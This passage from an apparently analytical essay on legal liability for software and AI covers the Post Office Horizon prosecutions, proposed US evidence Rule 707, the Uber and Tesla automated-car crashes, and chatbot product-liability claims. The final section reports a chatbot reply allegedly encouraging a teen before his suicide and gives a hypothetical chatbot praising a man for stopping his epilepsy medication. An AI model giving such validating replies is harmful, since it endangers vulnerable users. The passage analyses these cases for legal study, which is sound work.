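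Courts then applied an older common-law rule to computers. Judges had long presumed that devices such as speedometers and traffic lights were working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. If a defendant raises a real doubt, the prosecution must prove that the computer worked. The Commission had recognised that a defendant might know nothing about the machine, and said that courts could ask for very little evidence from someone who couldn't be expected to have more.

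The old belief enters the reasoning about error as the causal claim. If a court presumes that the code and the stored values are sound, it must conclude that a wrong figure nobody spotted at once came from the input, and so from the person at the keyboard.

### From a screen fault to a criminal charge

In 2015 a sub-postmaster, one of the self-employed people who run branches under contract, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash at a branch connected with Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen did not close as it should have, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. Horizon recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000.

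Suppose the branch already held £10,000. It now has £18,000 in the safe, but its accounts show £42,000, so Horizon reports a shortfall of £24,000 even though no money is missing. The Post Office corrected the figure at Dalmellington, but it did not do so for other sub-postmasters whose shortfalls nobody traced to a fault.

At the end of the accounting period, the sub-postmaster has to declare her cash. Her contract makes her liable for losses caused by her own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treats almost any shortfall as such a loss. She can pay the £24,000 herself or accept it as a debt. Or she can declare £42,000, so that the accounts balance and the branch can open in the morning, and hope that the money turns up. That false declaration exposes her to a charge of false accounting, even if there was never any loss.

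Then auditors arrive and count £18,000. In England and Wales the Post Office investigated its own suspects and brought its own prosecutions, so the alleged victim also decided what to look for and what to hand over. It produces the Horizon record, which the court presumes to be right. To cast doubt on it she needs error logs that Fujitsu holds, or at least the knowledge that other branches have had the same trouble, and the helpline has told her that nobody else has. She is left to explain where £24,000 went when it never existed. (People who supervise automated cars can find themselves in a similar position after a crash.)

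Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, admitted false accounting in 2007 after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Its own investigator had found no evidence that she stole anything. Seema Misra fought her case in 2010. Her expert raised possible faults in Horizon and asked for more data, which is roughly what the presumption requires of a defendant, but this was not enough without the Post Office's records. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

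The fact that Horizon handled the vast majority of transactions correctly is a weak defence of the presumption, because prosecutors chose branches that showed shortfalls rather than picking them at random. Suppose, for illustration, that a software fault creates a large false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000, and that theft creates a real one equally often. Across 12,000 branches, that makes about 14 false shortfalls and 14 thefts a year. Although the software gets 99.99% of the accounts right, a large shortfall is as likely to come from a software fault as from theft. A jury trying a sub-postmaster needs to know those even odds, and can't work them out from the software's accuracy rate alone.

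### What the courts found

By the usual estimate, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* gives the same figure for wrongful prosecutions, and published counts do not always distinguish prosecutions from convictions.

The first full examination of the software came in a civil case. Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led 555 claimants against the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could and did cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. He found that the original version was "not remotely robust" and compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was sound to maintaining that the earth is flat. Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's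 knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. The judges held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made fair trials impossible, and that bringing the prosecutions was an affront to the conscience of the court. They said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss.

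Individual appeals were slow, so in May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, in the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. Scotland passed its own Act soon after. The Westminster Act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, as well as cases involving Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters as an MP, told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal.

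### What was written and what was meant

A program does what its programmers wrote, which may not be what they meant. An ordinary bug, such as a plus sign typed for a minus, contradicts only the intent claim. Horizon's faults often contradicted the specification claim as well. At Dalmellington, programmers had written code that kept the screen open and code that recorded a delivery when a user pressed Enter. Each piece may have looked reasonable to its author, but together they counted one delivery four times, a rule no one wrote or chose. The specification claim can therefore fail even in a rule-based program that does no learning.

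Even when Horizon's records were wrong, it was doing what it was programmed to do, since the code and the keystrokes could hardly have produced anything else. In that sense it was "working". Under a presumption that computers operate correctly, it is unclear whether "correctly" means according to the code or according to the facts. A ledger can at least be checked against the cash that arrived. A learned system can be harder to judge, because there may be no written rule to compare its output with. If a face-matching program picks out the wrong man, its stored values may be exactly the ones that training produced, with nothing in the machine broken.

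### Keeping, reversing or narrowing the presumption

In January 2025 the British Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing the rule. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, said that a blanket "no questions asked" approach to digital evidence could devastate people's lives. But the ministry warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow cases down.

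Baroness Levitt, another justice minister, gave the fullest argument for keeping the presumption, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026). She said an estimated 90% of criminal cases involve computer evidence, most of it uncontroversial, such as CCTV footage or hospital notes. Without the presumption, she argued, the prosecution would have to prove reliability every time, and good defence lawyers would insist on it. She added that many rape and domestic abuse cases depend on social media messages, and that British authorities cannot compel foreign platforms to certify their systems.

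She also reported that respondents to the call for evidence had not agreed that there was a problem to solve. Some blamed the Horizon convictions on prosecutors who withheld evidence, and the government had been inclined to agree from the start. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported the government's view that changing the presumption could not protect defendants from a party that misleads the court.

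This argument has considerable merit. Long after section 69 was repealed, Fujitsu employees kept signing witness statements that closely followed its wording and declared that the system had been operating properly, and these statements did not help the defendants. But the argument doesn't show that the presumption was harmless. Prosecutors who don't have to address reliability until the defence finds a fault have much less reason to look for one, and can withhold what they know at little risk.

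In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, arguing that a lone defendant cannot take on a corporation "let alone look in the black box". In March she proposed a narrower clause, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court was reasonably satisfied was reliable. Levitt objected that this would still cover routine material such as police body-worn video. That seems a weaker objection than her first one, since a judge could have found that there was no reasonable challenge to the video. Levitt's better point was that mistakes in a statute are hard to correct.

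Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that criminal justice there had not stopped functioning. Levitt, who had supplied the comparisons, admitted that they needed more work.

Another option is to narrow the presumption to certain kinds of evidence. When the government opened its call for evidence, DIGIT reported that the government might distinguish text messages and social media posts from evidence specifically generated by software. Courts would then not have to inquire into every text message, but somebody would have to draw the boundary, and Levitt said that even experts who want reform disagree about what counts as computer evidence. It would be a mistake to base the boundary on how sophisticated the software is, because Horizon was ordinary accounting software. It would be better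 to ask how much of the case depends on the output and whether anything outside the computer confirms it.

The government chose a similar approach, through procedural rules. Levitt promised that the Lord Chancellor would invite the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, to require safeguards and fuller disclosure where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, which left the presumption in place. The committee's agenda for 1 May (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) included "hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer" and rules to encourage compliance with *existing* conditions for admissibility, which sounds more modest than what Levitt described. Better disclosure would have helped Misra more than a signed certificate, but it depends on the prosecutor having the records and handing them over.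 The civil courts, where the Post Office also pursued sub-postmasters, have separate rules.

The courts have had software problems too. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, describes revelations that the courts service covered up a bug that caused evidence to disappear or seem to disappear.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In American federal courts, a party who calls an expert must show under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence that the expert's methods are reliable and reliably applied. But if a police officer who knows nothing about face-matching software runs it and reads out the result, there is no expert, and Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to these rules, therefore proposed a new Rule 707. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the Rule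 702 standard if the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony.

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The published text exempted simple scientific instruments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025), but most commenters still found "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers any computer printout. Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Her wording would at least have kept attention on what a party uses the output to prove.

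The committee chose the term "artificial intelligence" for its redraft, which appears in the May report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The redraft covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert after all. Under the draft note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the system's reliability has not been shown. An expert might overcome this by describing the training and producing studies that show a low error rate.

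The redraft therefore assumes that people set the system's goal, but not that they wrote its behaviour, and it calls for evidence that the system is accurate. Calling for that evidence is nearly the opposite of the English presumption. The note also suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine". Unless the studies tested cases like the defendant's, a low error rate could still mislead a jury about an individual case, for the same reason as in the branch accounts.

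The rule would probably not cover a system like Horizon in the United States, because a running cash balance is not normally expert opinion and is hard to classify as a prediction, recommendation or decision. Much AI legislation has a similar gap for rule-based software.

The rule is also not close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee decided against releasing the redraft for comment and planned to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

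Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wants to fill the gap with the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces his proposal to extend the rule to statements by AI and use the existing framework to decide which ones a court should admit. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit because the usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Another difficulty is the rule's exception for routine business records, which admits them unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. Courts might therefore admit an AI system's regular logs on much the same terms as they admitted Horizon's accounts.

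## Human supervisors of automated cars in the Uber and Tesla crashes

Sub-postmasters had to answer for Horizon's figures, which they could not check. People who supervise automated cars have to answer for a computer's driving, but they can usually see the road and take over, so it is harder to say how much of the blame they deserve. Two fatal crashes in the United States, thirteen months apart, had very different legal outcomes. After the first, prosecutors charged the supervisor of the Uber car but not the company. After the second, a jury put most of the fault on the driver of the Tesla but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

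### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

In March 2018 Uber was testing self-driving software in Tempe, Arizona, on Volvo SUVs that each carried one employee, who had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, when one of these cars hit her at 39 mph. She died at the scene. The employee in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, was unhurt.

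The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates transport accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Uber crash from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
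|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no predicted path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; planned to steer around it |
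| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. It could predict that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but because the software repeatedly discarded her earlier positions, it did not predict that she was about to enter the SUV's lane.

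Uber's engineers had also made no provision for pedestrians who meant to cross away from a crosswalk. The software might still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. (In one passage the NTSB blames the missing provision for the wrong labels too, but its fuller description of the software suggests that the gap affected only the predicted path.)

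When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. If braking could only make the impact less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Vasquez therefore got her first warning a fifth of a second before impact.

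The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which makes the result look better, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

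The causal claim holds for every row of the table. The specification claim also holds for more of the car's behaviour than one might expect. The flickering labels probably came from learned software rather than from rules someone wrote. But people wrote the rules that discarded the tracking history and delayed braking, and they decided to switch off Volvo's system. Uber later changed all of these. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

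Nobody at Uber wanted the car to hit anyone, so the intent claim is false if taken literally. But the danger was foreseeable. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped out like jaywalkers, and several operators said they routinely encountered real jaywalkers. The company knew about the hazard and had left the operators to deal with it.

### One job

Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her final glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone, according to Newsday (2023). If so, Uber had more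 to do with the distraction, but that would not change the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of precautions against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine closely when it rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. In the ten months or so to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, but supervisors seldom reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received a performance award.

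Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a possible conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019, more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she gave no further explanation. In the same letter, she recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019).

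Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The mental element concerned Vasquez's decision to look away, so nobody had to settle what Uber's engineers knew or intended. She could have overridden the software, so the prosecution treated her as being in control. But anyone who believed that a machine does only what its programmers order would have looked harder at Uber, whose engineers had written several of the rules that failed to protect Herzberg. To convict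 Uber, a prosecutor would still have had to prove a guilty state of mind in a company that had spread those decisions among many people, which may be why the case against one distracted operator looked much simpler.

### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot combines cruise control that adapts to traffic with automatic steering. It is a Level 2 system on the car industry's scale of automation, so the driver must keep watching the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts the parties mostly agreed on before trial.

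On that road Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not warn him about any of them or apply its emergency brakes. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking. The car ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he was badly injured.

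McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that driving safely was his responsibility, but testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

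Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because there was no evidence that McGee's car departed from Tesla's intended design, according to the defence law firm WSHB. The jury still had to decide whether the design and the warnings were good enough. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could switch it on where it was not designed to work, including the two-lane road where McGee crashed, and because it did too little to make them pay attention. The NTSB had asked carmakers to fix both problems after an earlier fatal Tesla crash, and Tesla had not replied.

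Tesla answered the warning claim by saying that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom thought the jury instead had to consider whether it was obvious that drivers could not rely on *Autopilot* to avoid a collision, given the product's name and public claims by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Two days before the crash, Musk had said that human intervention would soon make such cars less safe.

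The owner's manual said never to depend on these features to avoid a crash. Under Florida law, a driver who has not read a warning usually cannot argue that it was inadequate, and McGee apparently had not read this one. Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters that the claim still survived, partly because the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, where the warnings might be hard to find. Tesla was relying on much the same handover by manual that Matthias described, which works badly when the manufacturer's chief executive is publicly telling users something different.

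### Two-thirds of the fault and a fifth of the money

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025), and maintained that its technology had nothing to do with the crash.

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down what Tesla owes as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Compensation totals $42.6 million, less than a fifth of what Tesla has to pay. If the $42.6 million is Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the plaintiffs' whole loss at about $129 million.

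It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla for his own injuries. Most earlier fatal Autopilot crashes had killed the driver, so juries seldom had an easy way to hold both the driver and Tesla responsible.

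The punitive damages are probably the part of the verdict most at risk on appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla, argues that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which doesn't require fault, while Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. It also cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case. A separate complaint is that the award is too large. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or about $387 million if it counts all of them.

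The group is right that strict liability does not establish Tesla's state of mind, but the jury had other evidence of it. The lawyers stressed Autopilot's history of crashes and suggested at trial that Tesla had deleted data about this one. Tesla also had the record of McGee's 23 lockouts. At most, this evidence shows that Tesla knew drivers were not supervising Autopilot properly and kept selling it in much the same way, not that Tesla intended a car to run a stop sign. This narrower version of the intent claim does not depend on who wrote or trained the software.

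Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending.

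Neither outcome depended on the idea that the software merely carried out its programmers' wishes. Vasquez was guilty because she could have stopped the car and had recklessly failed to keep watching. The jury in *Benavides* accepted that McGee could have stopped his car too, but also held Tesla responsible for making it so easy for him not to watch. Part of the difference is that civil juries can divide fault into percentages, which criminal courts can't do. But prosecutors can charge more than one party, and in Tempe they charged only Vasquez.

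### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had only limited control over what the system did. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots who took over misread the situation. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

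Elish's idea fits Vasquez only in part. She had real control, because she could have prevented the crash by looking up. But Uber had put her alone in a car that seldom needed her, switched off the Volvo's own safeguard, and given her a warning that came too late to use. Elish's idea doesn't excuse Vasquez, but it does explain why it was odd that the criminal case ended with her.

There is some experimental evidence that people judge such crashes the way Elish feared. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues gave people hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, which did the driving, and a secondary driver, which could override it. They varied which of the two was a person and which was a machine. In some cases, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly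 intervened. In others, the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries who reasoned this way would put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their software, and suggested that national legislation might work better.

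The split of fault in *Benavides* fits this finding, but the $200 million award does not look like too little pressure on Tesla. One verdict can't refute an experiment, and the jurors knew much more than the participants did. They had learned about the lockouts and Tesla's marketing, whereas a short description of a crash mentions only a driver and a car.

In a later study by Beckers and colleagues, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash but still blamed the driver most. So explaining to jurors that supervising a machine is difficult may not be enough. Some may take the view, which is not absurd, that a driver who agreed to supervise should answer for failing, however hard the task was.

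### Moving responsibility, or requiring a supervisor

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to avoid the problem by separating driving from supervising. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. Before the authorities approve such a car, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the manufacturer or software developer.

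The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, she generally commits no offence if the car speeds, runs a red light or otherwise drives illegally. She stays responsible for other things, including insurance, and must take over if the car signals her to and gives her enough time. The company is not prosecuted for careless driving in her place, but regulators can fine it or withdraw its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it hides or misstates important safety information. An Act of 2018 already makes the insurer pay compensation first when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself.

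Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this protection, since both had to monitor their cars. In effect, the Act does not treat a car as self-driving if someone must watch it constantly. That is clearer than the arrangement in Tempe, but it leaves drivers of Level 2 cars in roughly the same position as McGee. The Act helps them mainly by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can safely drive itself unmonitored. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with pilots of commercial services from spring 2026.

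The European Union's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach for AI uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations), disregard or override the system's output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

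Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules, but the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpone this to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

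Article 14 doesn't make the human supervisor liable, but requiring a supervisor means there will be someone close to the accident whom others can blame. The article's effect depends heavily on how strictly regulators read the word "effectively". If they had applied that requirement to Uber's software, an alert a fifth of a second before impact is very unlikely to have passed, but a button that lets the operator take over at any time might have looked adequate on paper.

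### Whether people can supervise

There is little good evidence that people can supervise automation in the way these laws expect. The NTSB reviewed research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring and concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures. People also get worse at this as the system becomes more reliable, because someone who rarely sees a failure stops looking for one. Making the software safer can therefore make its supervisor less effective, so counting the software's errors doesn't show whether the two together are safer.

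Human oversight has similar problems outside transport. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require of them. He worried that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable without making it much safer.

Telling supervisors to pay attention achieves little by itself. McGee's car warned him repeatedly, and on the day of the crash he had already been locked out of Autopilot once and was one warning chime short of a second lockout. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, later found that Autopilot did much of the driving but had weak safeguards on its use, which encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. Tesla issued a recall to strengthen those safeguards. An expert for the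 plaintiffs thought the recall's changes would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot before he reached the junction. The regulator still opened a second investigation into whether the recall had gone far enough, noting 20 further crashes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

Uber's changes after Herzberg's death give some idea of what serious supervision requires. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited each person to four hours in the driving seat per shift. It also installed a camera that alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. A year later, it was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

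## Garcia v. Character Technologies and chatbots as defective products

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could point to features that Tesla's engineers had designed, such as the weak checks on driver attention. A chatbot mostly does harm through what it writes, and no engineer wrote the words. American product liability law developed around objects that somebody had planned, so courts now have to decide what counts as the design of a sentence produced by a trained model.

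Most American courts sort defects into three kinds, and the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, sets a different test for each. A manufacturing defect is one unit's departure from the intended design, and the maker is liable for it even after taking all possible care. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks. These tests assume that the designer had a plan or could at least have foreseen the danger.

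### One bad reply and three tests

Suppose a man with epilepsy tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his medicine and feels clear-headed for the first time in years. The chatbot congratulates him on trusting himself. Two days later he has a seizure on the stairs and breaks his back. Nobody at the company that made the chatbot wrote the reply or wanted anyone to receive it.

His lawyer would like to prove a manufacturing defect, because the developer could not then defend itself by showing that it had been careful. The textbook example is a single bottle that explodes because of a flaw in its glass. But the man's chatbot has no flaw of its own, since every user gets the same stored values. The lawyer might answer that the intended design is the developer's description of how its chatbot should behave, such as the Model Spec that OpenAI publishes. If such a document tells the chatbot not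 to encourage dangerous decisions, the reply departs from it, as the flawed bottle departs from its drawings. Another user who sent the same message might have received a sensible answer.

This argument would make the developer strictly liable for every reply that fell short of the standards in its own document, while a rival that had promised less would be liable for less. A court would probably not want to punish developers for writing down high standards.

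To prove a design defect, the lawyer needs to propose an alternative design. If a car's fuel tank catches fire, an engineer can propose moving it and test the result. No line of code produced the congratulations, so nobody can propose a better one. The lawyer could propose different training, but her expert would have to show that the retrained model would have answered this man better without getting worse elsewhere. The experiments with insecure code showed how far the effects of a small change in training can spread. It is easier to propose something outside the model, such as a second program that checks replies about medicines before anyone sees them.

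Courts often judge such a proposal by comparing its costs with the harm it would prevent. The numbers in this example are invented. The chatbot handles 50 million health conversations a year, and 100 of them lead to a serious injury that costs $400,000 on average. The checking program would prevent 70 of those injuries.

| Effect of adding the checking program | Per year |
|---|---|
| 70 injuries prevented, at $400,000 each | saves $28 million |
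| 50 million conversations checked, at 10 cents each | costs $5 million |
| 500,000 useful replies wrongly blocked, at $10 each | costs $5 million |

The program saves $28 million and costs $10 million, so the chatbot looks defective without it. To reach that result, a jury needs to know how often the chatbot gives such replies, which developers can measure, but not why it gives them. In this respect the test suits learned systems quite well.

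The answer could easily change, though. Suppose that when the program blocks useful replies, one in every 10,000 people affected is seriously injured for lack of advice they needed. That adds 50 injuries, or $20 million, and the program costs more than it saves. Hardly anyone outside the company could estimate that rate, and the company may never have tried to.

The warning test has a different problem. The developer probably warned the man that the chatbot can make mistakes, but that is true of everything it writes, so he learned very little about this reply. He needed to know that the chatbot tends to approve of whatever a user has just decided. A developer can only warn of that tendency after discovering it, so the parties soon end up arguing about what the developer should have tested for.

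Florida and California, where most of the prominent chatbot cases began, have rules that favor plaintiffs more than the *Restatement* does. In 2015 the Florida Supreme Court refused to make plaintiffs prove a reasonable alternative design, and it asks mainly whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California courts accept that test too. They also let a plaintiff show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer sued in California might therefore have to produce the missing figure itself.

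### The facts alleged in Garcia

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. The app was then rated suitable for children of 12 and over. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out the allegations made by his mother, Megan Garcia, which the judge had to assume were true at that stage of the case.

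Sewell talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a few months he had left his basketball team and was spending more time alone in his room. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys and felt he had fallen in love with her. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys chatbot what it would say if he could come home right now. It answered, "please do my sweet king". He then took his own life.

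Taken alone, that last reply reads like a line from a love story and mentions neither death nor self-harm. A program that checked each reply for dangerous words would very likely have let it through. The reply's meaning depended on months of earlier conversation and on the reader's age and state of mind.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed the language model LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google staff had worried that users would read too much meaning into such a model's output. The founders left in 2021 and launched their own app the following year. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to their technology and rehired them both.

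### Whether the app is a product, and whether its output is speech

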